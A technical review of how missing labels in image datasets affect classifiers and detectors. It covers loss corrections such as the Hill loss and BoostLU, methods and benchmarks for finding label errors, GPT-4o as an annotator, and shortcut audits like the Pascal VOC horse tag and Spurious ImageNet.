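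The Hill loss of Zhang and colleagues replaces $-\log(1-p)$ with $(1.5-p)\,p^2$ for blank labels, where $p$ is the predicted probability. The gradient of $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to the logit is $p$, so training pushes the score down hardest when the classifier is most confident that the object is there. The gradient of the Hill loss is $3p^2(1-p)^2$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$ and then falls. For an unlabeled keyboard predicted at 0.95, the gradient drops from 0.95 to less than 0.01.

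They also propose self-paced loss correction, which counts a blank as a presence whenever its predicted probability exceeds 0.6, starting after the first pass through the data. The method relies on the observation that the few blanks with high scores early in training are nearly all missing labels. Later, the network memorises the false negatives, and the scores no longer distinguish missing labels from true absences. The results are sensitive to the threshold. With 40% of COCO's labels left, mAP was 75.7 at a threshold of 0.6 but only 55.8 at 0.5.

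| Training method, COCO with one label per image | mAP | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All labels, for comparison | 80.3 | 74.9 |
| Assume-negative | 68.6 | 43.8 |
| Weakened zeros | 70.2 | 58.0 |
| Label smoothing | 70.5 | 40.9 |
| ROLE | 70.9 | 57.6 |
| Hill loss | 73.2 | 65.5 |
| Self-paced correction | 73.2 | 61.6 |

These are real gains, and the Hill loss makes up about 40% of the lost mAP. But weakened zeros, label smoothing and the Hill loss share a limit. They are functions of the recorded label and the predicted score alone, so with unlimited data the best output depends on the image only through $ef$, the probability that the label is recorded. With weakened zeros, for instance, training converges to

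$$q = \frac{ef}{ef + \gamma(1-ef)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of a zero. This rises with $ef$, so it moves the cutoff and leaves the order alone. In the earlier example, the doubtful street bicycle ($ef = 0.36$) would still rank above the clear kitchen bicycle ($ef = 0.27$). The gains in mAP must come from how a real network learns from limited data, for example by memorising fewer false negatives.

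Correcting labels by their scores could make uneven omission worse. A clear street bicycle scores 0.81, above the threshold of 0.6, so its missing label would be restored, while a clear kitchen bicycle scores 0.27 and would stay marked as absent. The street propensity would rise towards 1 while the kitchen propensity stayed at 0.3. These scores are from the end of training, and early scores may differ. The tests of this method deleted labels at random, so they could not have revealed the problem.

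### How omission changes attribution maps

mAP shows that missing labels do harm but not whether a classifier has started to rely on the wrong things. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap between Model Explanations in Partially Annotated Multi-label Classification*, looked at this with class activation maps (CAMs). They trained two ResNet-50 networks on COCO, one with all labels and one with partial labels and assume-negative training, and compared their maps for the same test images.

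A network like ResNet-50 ends with a stack of feature maps $F_1, \dots, F_D$, each of which responds to some visual pattern at every position in the image. The CAM for category $c$ adds them up with that category's output weights:

$$M_c(u) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} W_{cd}\,F_d(u)$$

Here $u$ is a position. The logit $g_c$, which is the category's score before conversion to a probability, is the average of $M_c$ over all positions. Each value in the map is therefore that position's contribution to the score. This is exact for the final layer, but it doesn't show what the earlier layers responded to.

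For each category present in a test image, Kim and colleagues ranked the positions by their values in each of the two maps and computed the correlation between the rankings. The correlations were mostly positive. As a control, they compared the maps from the network trained on full labels with a bright spot in the middle of the image. Those correlations were spread widely around zero, so a shared preference for the centre doesn't fully explain the agreement between the two maps.

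For categories that were present, the average of the top 5% of values was much lower in the network trained on partial labels. The bottom 5% hardly changed, and neither did the values for absent categories. On a picture of a bicycle, both networks would highlight roughly the same region, but the one trained on partial labels would give it a lower score.

Kim and colleagues explain the lower scores by the slope of the loss. If $p$ is the predicted probability, the slope with respect to the logit is $p-1$ when the target is 1 and $p$ when the target is 0. Replacing a correct 1 with a false 0 therefore changes the slope by

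$$p - (p-1) = 1$$

whatever the value of $p$. For a keyboard predicted at 0.95, a correct label pushes the logit up with a force of 0.05, while a false negative pushes it down with a force of 0.95. Because the loss averages over $C$ categories, the total difference for an image is the number of its false negatives divided by $C$.

Over many training steps these extra pushes lower the logit, and with it the average of the map. Pictures with the label push the logit back up, and the two effects balance at $ef$. The derivation doesn't explain the empirical finding that the peaks fall so much more than the rest of the map.

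It led Kim and colleagues to a simple repair. Their function BoostLU multiplies every positive value in the map by 5 and leaves the negative values alone:

$$\text{BoostLU}(x) = \max(x, 5x)$$

The logit is then the average of the boosted map. Boosting only the positive values lets a small region of strong evidence for the category outweigh a large area of weak evidence against it, whereas multiplying the whole map by 5 would keep the images in the same order.

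Adding BoostLU to a trained classifier that had treated missing labels as negatives raised its mAP from 64.6 to 66.3 on COCO and from 86.1 to 87.3 on Pascal VOC, without retraining. Using BoostLU during training as well reduced the COCO score to 65.3, because it also amplifies the effect of false negatives. BoostLU worked better with a method that ignores the unannotated labels with the largest losses, which are often false negatives. That method scored 70.6 alone and 72.8 with BoostLU, compared with 76.8 for training on complete labels. On Open Images, where the missing labels were not removed artificially, BoostLU raised mAP over 5,000 categories from 82.5 to 83.9. These gains don't prove that BoostLU reverses the harm from missing labels, because it might also raise the score of a classifier trained on complete labels.

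The comparison of maps counts against the expectation that missing labels produce shortcuts. In this test, omitting labels weakened the classifier's response to the right evidence but did not redirect it to the wrong evidence. The "right" evidence here means whatever the fully labelled network used, which may include some context. A positive correlation over a whole test set could also hide a few categories whose maps did move.

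The way the labels were deleted matters more. In their benchmark experiments, Kim and colleagues followed Cole and colleagues in keeping one label per image, chosen with equal probability from the categories present. A label's chance of being kept therefore depended on how many other categories were in the image, but not on which ones they were or where the picture was taken. Such deletions would not train a classifier to treat a kitchen as evidence against a bicycle. Arroyo and colleagues and Jin and colleagues experimented with uneven rules but did not repeat the comparison of maps, so it is not known whether the highlighted regions would stay the same if omission depended on the setting.

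### Deleting boxes from detection data

When an object's bounding box is missing, a detector is trained to treat that object's pixels as background. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection with Sparsely Annotated Label*, using KAIST, a dataset of street scenes photographed simultaneously in visible light and infrared. Annotators of such images tend to miss small or partly hidden pedestrians, so the researchers deleted mostly small boxes.

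They report the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that the detector overlooks, averaged over several tolerances for false alarms. Lower is better.

| Boxes deleted | KAIST, ordinary training | KAIST, Lee and colleagues' method | LLVIP, ordinary training | LLVIP, Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 13.9 | 8.6 | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 31.9 | 23.5 | 17.8 | 11.7 |

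Deleting 30% of the boxes nearly doubled the miss rate on both KAIST and LLVIP, a similar dataset collected in low light. As with the size rule for image labels, this increase reflects both having fewer boxes and losing the small ones.

Their deletion program passes through the images repeatedly, each time removing the smallest remaining box from images that have more than one. A small pedestrian who is alone in an image therefore always keeps the box, while one of the same size can lose it if a larger pedestrian is also present. With 30% of the boxes removed, the miss rate on KAIST rose more by day (from 8.0 to 15.5) than at night (from 7.0 to 10.9), although the rule ignores the time of day. The daytime images may contain more groups or more distant pedestrians, which could explain why the rule affected the two settings differently.

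Lee and colleagues' method trains a second detector to propose the missing boxes, gives more weight to proposals that resemble annotated pedestrians, and pastes extra pedestrians into the training images. It lowers the miss rate on KAIST by 5.3 points when 30% of the boxes are missing and by 1.1 points when none are, so most of the benefit comes from compensating for missing boxes. Calibrated Teacher, an earlier method that also proposes missing boxes, reduced the miss rate from 13.9% to 10.5% when 30% of the boxes were missing but raised it from 7.6% to 9.9% when the labels were complete. A team that doesn't know how incomplete its labels are could therefore make its detector worse by trying to compensate for missing boxes.

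### Companion objects

Under nearly all of these deletion rules, an object's chance of keeping its label depends on what else is in the picture. A classifier trained on the remaining labels might therefore give an object a lower score when other objects are present. The published scores would hide this effect because they average over objects that appear alone and objects that appear with others. A simple test would be to group the test images by the number of categories they contain and compare how classifiers trained on full and partial labels score the same clearly visible objects. If missing labels cause the effect, the gap between the two classifiers should widen as the number of categories increases.

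Kim's maps are weak evidence that the penalty is small, or at least not concentrated in any part of the image. If companions had become strong evidence against a category, the lowest values in its maps should have dropped, but they hardly changed. However, a weak penalty spread over the whole image would be hard to see in the lowest 5% of values.

To test whether missing labels teach a classifier to use a particular co-occurring object, an experimenter has to delete labels based on whether that object is present. For example, they could delete COCO's "cup" labels mostly from training pictures that contain a laptop, then erase the laptop from test pictures in which a cup is clearly visible. A classifier that learned the deletion rule should give the cup a higher score once the laptop is gone. If the training images had instead been collected mostly from offices, so that laptops and cups usually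 appeared together, a classifier relying on that link should give the cup a lower score. The direction of the change would therefore help distinguish a shortcut caused by missing labels from one caused by the choice of images.

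## Tests of automatic methods for finding missing labels

Unlike an experimenter who deletes labels, a team with an ordinary dataset doesn't know which labels are missing, and annotating everything again can take thousands of hours. Several automatic methods are therefore designed to pick out the images or boxes most worth checking by hand.

Wrong labels are easier to find than missing ones. A person can look for wrong labels by checking whether each existing box contains the labeled object. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* that finding a missing label requires searching the whole image. An automatic method has to propose what should be labeled, and its proposals come from a model trained on labels that may also be incomplete.

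### Confident learning for image labels

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021, compares each image's label with a classifier's predicted probabilities. The classifier must not have trained on that image, because it might have memorised the label. The usual solution is cross-validation, which splits the dataset into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four, makes predictions for the fifth, and repeats until every image has a prediction.

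For a category such as "bicycle", the program then averages the bicycle probability over all images labelled "bicycle" and uses the average as a threshold. An image without the label that reaches the threshold is probably missing it. This works well if annotators omit bicycles at a constant rate, because the omissions lower the threshold along with the probabilities.

But Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, note that confident learning assumes errors do not depend on the image. That assumption fails when annotators miss more labels in some scenes than in others. In the earlier example, the classifier scored clear street images 0.81 and clear kitchen images 0.27. If there are 100 of each, annotators labelled 81 of the street images and 27 of the kitchen images, so the threshold is about 0.68. The method therefore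 flags all 19 unlabelled street images, 9 of which contain a bicycle, but none of the 73 unlabelled kitchen images, 63 of which contain one.

### Methods for bounding boxes

Schubert and colleagues' own method, loss inspection, requires a two-stage detector, which first picks out regions that seem to contain an object and then assigns each region a category and adjusts its box. The method adds up the losses from both stages for each region, measured against the dataset's labels, and people review the regions with the highest totals. An unlabelled bicycle should be among them, because the detector gives a high object score to a region that counts as background under the labels.

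Schubert and colleagues prove that the loss separates correct labels from wrong ones under certain conditions. They assume that there are $C$ categories, that each label is wrong with the same probability $p_F$, and that the classifier has fitted the labels well. The classifier then assigns a probability near $1-p_F$ to the correct category and near $p_F/(C-1)$ to each of the others. Wrong labels therefore have a higher loss than correct ones as long as $p_F$ is clearly below $(C-1)/C$. With two categories, such as "bicycle" and "no bicycle", this limit is one half.

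Annotators in the kitchen example omit 70% of bicycles, which is above the limit. The classifier gives an unmistakable kitchen bicycle a probability of 0.3, so the loss is $-\log 0.7$, or 0.36, if the label is missing and $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20, if it is present. Reviewers using loss inspection would therefore check the bicycles that annotators had labelled correctly.

Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023), in *ObjectLab*, score whole images instead of regions. Their program uses cross-validation and considers only predicted boxes with a confidence above 0.95. It compares each with the nearest annotated box of the same category, mainly by overlap. A confident prediction with no similar annotated box suggests an overlooked object. For example, COCO's annotators missed a fire hydrant that the detector found with a confidence of 0.998. An overlooked object is most strongly suspected when the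 image has no box of that category at all, which is also the case that matters for an image classifier. The program scores misplaced boxes and wrong categories in a similar way and combines the three scores into one per image.

MetaDetect, another method, trains a second model to estimate how likely each of the detector's boxes is to be correct. If the estimate is high but the box matches no label, a label may be missing. A box counts as correct if it overlaps an annotated one by at least 50%, so the second model learns from the same labels it is supposed to check.

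A much simpler rule is to take every predicted box that matches no label and sort these boxes by the detector's confidence.

### A benchmark of real errors

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on errors they had planted themselves, or by reviewing a few hundred proposals. Penquitt and colleagues tested them on real errors, using their re-annotated versions of COCO, KITTI, Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. They counted missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong categories as errors, and accepted a proposal if it overlapped a real error by at least 10%. The detector Grounding DINO supplied the proposals for every method except loss inspection, which needs a two-stage detector and used Cascade R-CNN.

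On COCO, 37.9% of the simple rule's proposals were real errors (its precision), and they covered 51.1% of all real errors (its recall). COCO's 5,000 validation images have about 24,200 errors by this count, so reviewers would check roughly 32,600 boxes to find 12,400 errors and would miss the other 11,800. F1 combines the two figures as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.379 \times 0.511}{0.379 + 0.511} = 0.435$$

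or 43.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. It is high only if precision and recall both are. Checking every unmatched box would raise recall to 98%, but only 2% of the boxes would be real errors, and reviewers would have to look at more than a million of them.

| Method (F1) | COCO | KITTI | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by confidence | 43.5 | 59.3 | 44.1 | 34.2 |
| MetaDetect | 31.1 | 24.3 | 36.1 | 28.1 |
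| ObjectLab | 30.8 | 36.9 | 25.7 | 29.7 |
| Loss inspection | 19.2 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 26.0 |

The simple rule did best on all four datasets. The figures are somewhat too high for every method, because Penquitt and colleagues used the correct answers to choose each cutoff so that it maximised F1. A team cleaning its own dataset would have to guess the cutoff.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the specialised methods. ObjectLab scores images, so Penquitt and colleagues had to adapt it by multiplying each box's confidence by a measure of how suspicious its image is. Loss inspection was at a disadvantage because Cascade R-CNN was a much weaker detector on COCO and Pascal VOC. When all the methods used Cascade R-CNN, their F1 scores on Pascal VOC were between 9.1 and 9.7, and on COCO ObjectLab came first with 27.9, ahead of sorting by confidence with 24.8. Replacing the detector therefore changed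 the results more than replacing the scoring method.

The ranking also depends on which errors count. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only large, clear objects, MetaDetect had the highest F1 on three of the datasets, leading by less than a point on COCO and Pascal VOC and by 12 points on KITTI (40.7 against 28.8). All the methods had low precision in this test, partly because a proposal that correctly identified a small unlabelled object counted as a false alarm.

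### Planted errors and real ones

These scores are far below what earlier tests suggested. In those tests, Schubert and colleagues altered 20% of the labels in two datasets by deleting boxes, moving them, changing their categories or adding false ones. Loss inspection reached an F1 of up to 95.5 on letters pasted into photographs and 56.6 on street scenes.

Their own review of real errors was less encouraging. Among the 200 regions with the highest loss, they found one missing label on COCO and none on Pascal VOC, although they had noticed that missing labels were the most common error in both. The method also considers every existing label, and the top of the list was full of correctly labelled objects that the detector had failed to recognise. After they removed all regions that overlapped a label, 61% of the top 200 on COCO and 71.5% on Pascal VOC pointed to missing labels. These results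 are good for a short list, but they don't show how many errors remain further down the ranking.

In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison by testing one method on planted and real errors in the same Cityscapes images. They randomly deleted labels, changed the categories of others and added false labels, then trained a network to find these changes. The network's F1 score was 56.7 on planted errors and 12.1 on real ones.

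Most of that drop occurred because the real errors were rarer. The network raised about as many false alarms in the real test (4,568) as in the planted one (4,423), but there were only 459 known real errors to find, compared with 3,106 planted ones. Precision therefore fell from 40% to 7%. Recall fell less, from 96% to 70%. The list of 459 errors was also incomplete, since it came from reviewing the proposals of this method and one other. Some of the "false alarms" were probably real errors that nobody had confirmed, and errors that both methods missed were not counted in the recall.

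A test with planted errors can therefore overstate how well a method works. It can contain many more errors than the real dataset, which inflates precision, and the errors can be easier to find. Deleting labels at random mostly removes labels from objects that an annotator had noticed, whereas real omissions include many small or hidden objects that annotators overlooked.

### What a check costs

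The 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians, whose procedure is called Rechecked, measured how much human time such proposals save. Its annotators searched for every pedestrian in 1,497 images, where KITTI had 896 pedestrian labels. The strict count left out small or doubtful pedestrians and the "don't care" regions. On that count, annotators found 206 more pedestrians that KITTI had missed or boxed inaccurately, or about 18% of the combined total. Only 97 of the 206 had no box at all. On the loosest count, missed or inaccurately boxed pedestrians made up 49% of the combined total.

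The researchers then checked how many errors two detectors could have helped them find. Of 330 errors involving reasonably large and clear pedestrians, including those in "don't care" regions, YOLOX proposed boxes for 186 (missing 44%) and Cascade R-CNN for 260 (missing 21%). On the loosest count, up to 66% of the errors went undetected. Loss inspection, ObjectLab and MetaDetect could do little to find the missed errors, because they mainly rank boxes that a detector has already proposed. MetaDetect ranked YOLOX's boxes better than sorting by confidence did, but it ranked Cascade R-CNN's boxes worse.

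An annotator took 44 seconds on average to draw a box around a pedestrian. Eleven people took 38 seconds in total to answer "Is the object a pedestrian?" A box drawn by a person also needs this check, so using a detector's proposal saves the 44 seconds of drawing. However, reviewers also spend time on false proposals, so if 38% of proposals are real label errors, as in the COCO benchmark, checking takes about 100 seconds for each error found.

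Most of the time saved probably comes from annotators not having to search the images. In the 2026 re-annotation of KITTI, annotators drew or corrected each box at a point that someone had already marked. Penquitt and colleagues recorded 7 seconds per box and 18 seconds for 11 answers about its category.

Quick checks can also make a dataset worse. In the pedestrian study, the single question introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality checks added more errors than they removed. It worked better to ask separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing. This took 57 seconds per box, or 78 with extra answers for disputed cases.

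### Language models as annotators

Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, can list what is in a picture without training on the dataset's labels. Kisel and colleagues tested one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 2,972 difficult ImageNet images whose original labels their trained annotators had rejected. They asked GPT-4o to list all the ImageNet categories in each image.

Annotators then reviewed the images again with four unattributed suggestions in random order: GPT-4o's answer, the labels from the first round of corrections, ImageNet's original label and the prediction of another model, SigLIP 2. GPT-4o's answer had differed from the first corrections on about half of the images. Among these, annotators replaced the earlier labels with GPT-4o's answer or added it to them for 52.6% of images with one corrected label and 49.5% of images with several.

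The same check found errors in the human corrections. Among the disputed images, the first correction was completely wrong for 50.6% of those with one corrected label and 8.7% of those with several labels.

GPT-4o was useful for finding mistakes in this test, but the 50% figure applies only to hard images on which it disagreed with people. The random order kept annotators from favouring a known source, but they may still have accepted suggestions too readily. A control group that labelled the images without suggestions would show how much this affected the results. The test also couldn't reveal objects that both GPT-4o and the annotators missed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

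How an auditor groups the images can also affect the results. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten images at a time. When all ten had the same original label, GPT-4o often gave them all the same answer, and its agreement with ImageNet's labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0%. ImageNet's images are sorted by label, so an auditor who doesn't shuffle them would give away the labels that the model is supposed to check.

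### Detectors that share the annotators' habits

A detector trained on incomplete labels may miss the same objects the annotators left unlabelled. In the bicycle example, sorting by confidence puts clear street images ahead of clear kitchen images, although an unlabelled kitchen image is more likely to be missing a bicycle label. Cross-validation prevents a detector from memorising the labels of the image it is checking, but it doesn't solve this problem because the same annotators, with the same habits, labelled the other images.

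Schubert and colleagues found some sign that label errors are harder to detect when the training labels contain them too. On street scenes, loss inspection had an F1 of 56.6 when its detector had trained on the original labels, but 36.0 when the training labels contained the same kinds of planted errors as the test labels. These errors were random, so the detector had no consistent pattern of omission to learn. A consistent pattern might do more harm.

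The benchmark of real errors gives better evidence. Cascade R-CNN trained on each dataset's own labels, whereas Grounding DINO did not train on KITTI's.

| On KITTI | Cascade R-CNN | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| mAP on the original labels | 54.3 | 25.2 |
| mAP on the original labels, small objects | 60.3 | 17.5 |
| Label errors covered by its unmatched boxes | 62% | 100% |
| Best F1 when sorting by confidence | 29.3 | 59.3 |

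On the other three datasets, the detector with the higher mAP was also better at finding errors, but on KITTI it was worse. Cascade R-CNN failed to propose 38% of the KITTI errors. A general weakness at detecting small objects doesn't explain this, because the detector was far better at finding the small objects that KITTI's annotators had labelled. Like RT-DETR's lower score on the new KITTI labels, this suggests that the detector had learned which objects the annotators skipped.

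Part of the difference has other causes. Grounding DINO proposed about eight times as many boxes, which makes it easier to cover every error, and Cascade R-CNN had learned how KITTI's annotators place their boxes. For large, clear objects, Cascade R-CNN's proposals covered 95% of the errors. If it learned to ignore unlabelled objects, the effect therefore seems to be mostly on small ones. The pedestrian study likewise attributes its detectors' lack of small proposals to the scarcity of small objects in their training data.

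A model trained on a dataset's incomplete labels can learn to repeat their omissions, and the most direct way to avoid this is to use a model that never trained on those labels. In Kisel and colleagues' ranking, for example, EVA-02, which trained on ImageNet's labels, did worse than nearly all the other models on images whose single label had been corrected. But outside models have biases too. Grounding DINO proposed too few small boxes, and its shortfall was larger than Cascade R-CNN's. Language models learn partly from captions, which leave out much of what a picture shows. Several outside models may therefore agree that no labels are missing because they all overlook the same objects.

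Adding an outside network at one stage is also not enough if a later stage depends on the old labels. The method that learned from planted errors compares the labels with another network's predictions. It worked slightly better without the photograph than with it (an F1 of 57.6 against 56.7), so it depended almost entirely on those predictions. If the network had learned to skip an object, the method had little chance of finding it. An attribution map can also highlight an unlabelled object, but only if the classifier responds to that object.

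Annotators can measure what share of the missing labels a method finds by thoroughly searching a random sample of images without starting from a model's proposals. This search also covers objects that no model proposed. If the method does worse in kitchens than in streets, reviewers can rank images from the two settings separately, so that they compare a clearly visible bicycle in a kitchen only with other kitchen images.

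Experimenters could also delete labels in a pattern. For example, they could remove bicycle labels mostly from kitchens, train a detector on the remaining labels, and compare how many of the deleted labels each method recovers in kitchens and in streets. The tests described here that used planted errors altered labels at random, so a method could do well on them and still miss most of the unlabeled bicycles in kitchens.

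## Audits in which explanations exposed a shortcut or a missing label

Auditors use explanation methods to find out what a model responded to in an image. Comparing the model's predictions with the dataset's labels can turn up suspicious images, but it doesn't reveal this. In the best-known cases, auditors found that a classifier relied on something other than the object it was supposed to recognise. Occasionally they found an object that the annotators had not labelled.

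### The tag on the horse pictures

About a fifth of the horse pictures in the 2007 edition of Pascal VOC have a copyright tag at the bottom. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) reported in *Analyzing Classifiers* that a classifier relied on this tag. Researchers had already been using the benchmark for years.

One audit compared a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, describes the edges in many small patches, summarises the patches for several areas of the picture, and weights the summaries. On horses, the two classifiers had average precisions of 80.5 and 81.6 respectively, so the test scores gave no reason for suspicion.

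To see what each classifier used, the researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a category's score among the pixels. It starts from the output and works backwards through the layers. Each unit passes its relevance $R_j$ to the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. The pixel scores therefore add up to the original score. Pixels with positive scores raised the score for "horse", and those with negative scores lowered it.

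The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 would receive 30 and −29 times the unit's relevance. One remedy is to share out positive and negative contributions separately. Another is to add a constant to the denominator, which worked best for the Fisher classifier but means that its pixel scores no longer add up exactly. As a check, Bach and colleagues scrambled regions of each picture in order of relevance, and the Fisher classifier's score fell faster than when they scrambled them in random order.

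*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares relevance maps from a neural network and a Fisher classifier for a tagged picture of a horse. The network's relevance lay on the horse, while nearly all of the Fisher classifier's lay on the tag. Erasing the tag stopped the Fisher classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow made the Fisher classifier label it a horse. These edits are better evidence than the maps because they show that the tag changes the Fisher classifier's output.

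The horses are labelled correctly and VOC has no category for tags, so no label is missing. The correlation comes from the pictures that were collected, so more thorough labelling would not remove it, but cropping out the tags would.

The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them. Shown a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane". To measure this kind of reliance over a whole category, the researchers used the boxes that VOC's annotators had drawn:

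$$\mu = \frac{\text{average positive relevance per pixel outside the boxes}}{\text{average positive relevance per pixel inside the boxes}}$$

For the Fisher classifier, the ratio $\mu$ was highest for boats and aeroplanes, which it associated with water and sky. The neural network used less context overall, but its $\mu$ was relatively high for chairs, sofas and dining tables. Objects from these three VOC categories often appear together, so a classifier can learn to use one as evidence for another even when annotators label them all.

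The ratio is reliable only if the boxes are complete, because a missing box can make a sound classifier appear to depend on the background. Suppose a picture shows two horses, the annotators boxed only one, and a classifier spreads its relevance evenly over both horses and nowhere else. In the 2019 version, which averages only over pixels with positive relevance, $\mu$ is 1, whereas it would be 0 if both horses were boxed.

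### Sorting many maps at once

Nobody can study thousands of relevance maps closely, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis to group them. They compute a map for each image in a category, shrink the maps to the same size, and link each map to the ones most like it. They then use spectral clustering to look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. This method uses the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links, and a large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates the number of distinct groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

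The Fisher classifier's horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider. In another, it lay on hurdles and other riding-competition equipment, which are companion objects without a VOC category. The other two groups consisted of tagged pictures, one in portrait format and one in landscape.

The method also found a problem in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by eye. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded each picture by repeating its border pixels. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected its output. Because the cue came from the padding and not the photographs, the obvious repair would be to change how the program prepares the images rather than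 to collect new labels or photographs.

The tagged pictures fell into two groups because the clustering compares the location of the relevant pixels, not what they depict. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, placed handwritten digits in the four corners of an image and found that the clustering grouped the images mostly by corner instead of by digit. A tag that appeared in different positions could therefore be scattered across many small groups.

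### Bird feeders, graffiti and the Spurious ImageNet test

*Spurious Features Everywhere*, by Yannic Neuhaus and three colleagues, covers all 1,000 ImageNet categories. It splits each category's score into components instead of starting from maps of single images.

Just before its output, the network they used describes an image with 2,048 feature values $\phi_d(x)$. To score category $c$, it multiplies each value by a weight $W_{cd}$ and adds up the products $h_d(x) = W_{cd}\,\phi_d(x)$. Principal component analysis finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in which these products vary most among the category's training images. The contribution of direction $l$ to the score is

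$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_d v_{l,d}\Big)\; v_l \cdot \big(h(x)-\bar h\big)$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ over those images. The category's logit is exactly the sum of all the $\alpha_l(x)$ plus a constant. For "hummingbird", one component responds to feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images.

To find out what a component responds to, a program starts from a plain grey image and changes the pixels, within a limit, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. This produces meaningless noise in an ordinary network, so Neuhaus and colleagues used a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, where the procedure produces recognisable shapes. For each category, they made an image for each of the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to that category most confidently.

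A person then looked at each component's generated image and the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$, along with attribution maps made by Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM extends class activation maps to other network designs and other scores. It measures how much the score would change if a feature map $F_d$ became slightly stronger, averages that over all $N$ positions, and uses the result as the feature map's weight:

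$$a_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \frac{\partial g}{\partial F_d(u)}, \qquad M(u) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_d a_d\,F_d(u)\Big)$$

Here $g$ is the score to be explained. If $g$ is a category's logit in a network like ResNet-50, $a_d$ is proportional to the output weight $W_{cd}$, so the map is an ordinary class activation map without its negative values. For this audit $g$ was $\alpha_l$, so the map showed where the evidence for that one component was.

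The inspector marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the category, all five training images contained that thing, and the maps lay mostly outside the category's object. This took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours. 322 components in 230 categories remained after a second person checked the results. An earlier audit used single units of a network instead of components and accepted weaker evidence. It reported 630 spurious features in 357 categories, but missed the bird feeder.

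Next, the researchers tested whether the cue alone was enough to produce the label. They sorted the nine million pictures in Open Images by $\alpha_l$ and looked near the top for ones that showed the cue but not the object. Four classifiers, three of them ordinary networks, all labelled pictures of graffiti "freight car", eucalyptus leaves "koala" and water jets "fireboat". Some pictures of feeders showed bees, and the classifiers labelled these "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a "bee" category.

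Spurious ImageNet tests classifiers on pictures that show a cue without the object. It pairs 100 components with their categories and has 75 pictures for each pair. Two people had to agree that a picture showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to predict the category anyway. The test scores each classifier by AUC. For hummingbirds, this is the chance that the classifier gives a higher hummingbird probability to a random ImageNet test picture of a hummingbird than to a random cue-only picture. A classifier that ignored the cue should score close to 1.

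The table also includes SpuFix, a correction that subtracts the positive part of every spurious component from the logit:

$$g_c^{\text{fixed}}(x) = g_c(x) - \sum_{l \in S_c} \max\big(\alpha_l(x),\,0\big)$$

where $S_c$ is the set of components marked as spurious for category $c$. One feeder picture without a bird had a hummingbird probability of 0.94 and an $\alpha_l$ of 5.7. Subtracting 5.7 from the logit would lower the probability to about 0.05 if the other scores stayed the same.

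| Model | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (used for the search) | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
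| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |

Some classes had AUCs far below the average. For "flagpole", the robust network's AUC was 0.279, so a picture of a US flag without a pole usually got a higher flagpole score than a picture of an actual flagpole. But the test included pictures without the labelled object only if they had fooled at least two of four particular classifiers, which lowers the AUCs. The test is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model errs on ordinary feeder pictures.

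SpuFix needs no retraining. To transfer it to another network, a program finds the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the category's training images. The gains on other networks were much smaller than on the original, robust network, but accuracy also fell less, by at most 0.1 points on those in the table compared with 0.6 on the robust network. Because $\alpha_l$ was used both to choose the test pictures and to correct the scores, the researchers also collected 30 cue-only pictures without using any model. The robust network gave the spurious answer on 21 of them before the correction and 7 after it. SpuFix also lowers the score when a hummingbird really is at the feeder, so the bird's own features must raise the score enough to compensate.

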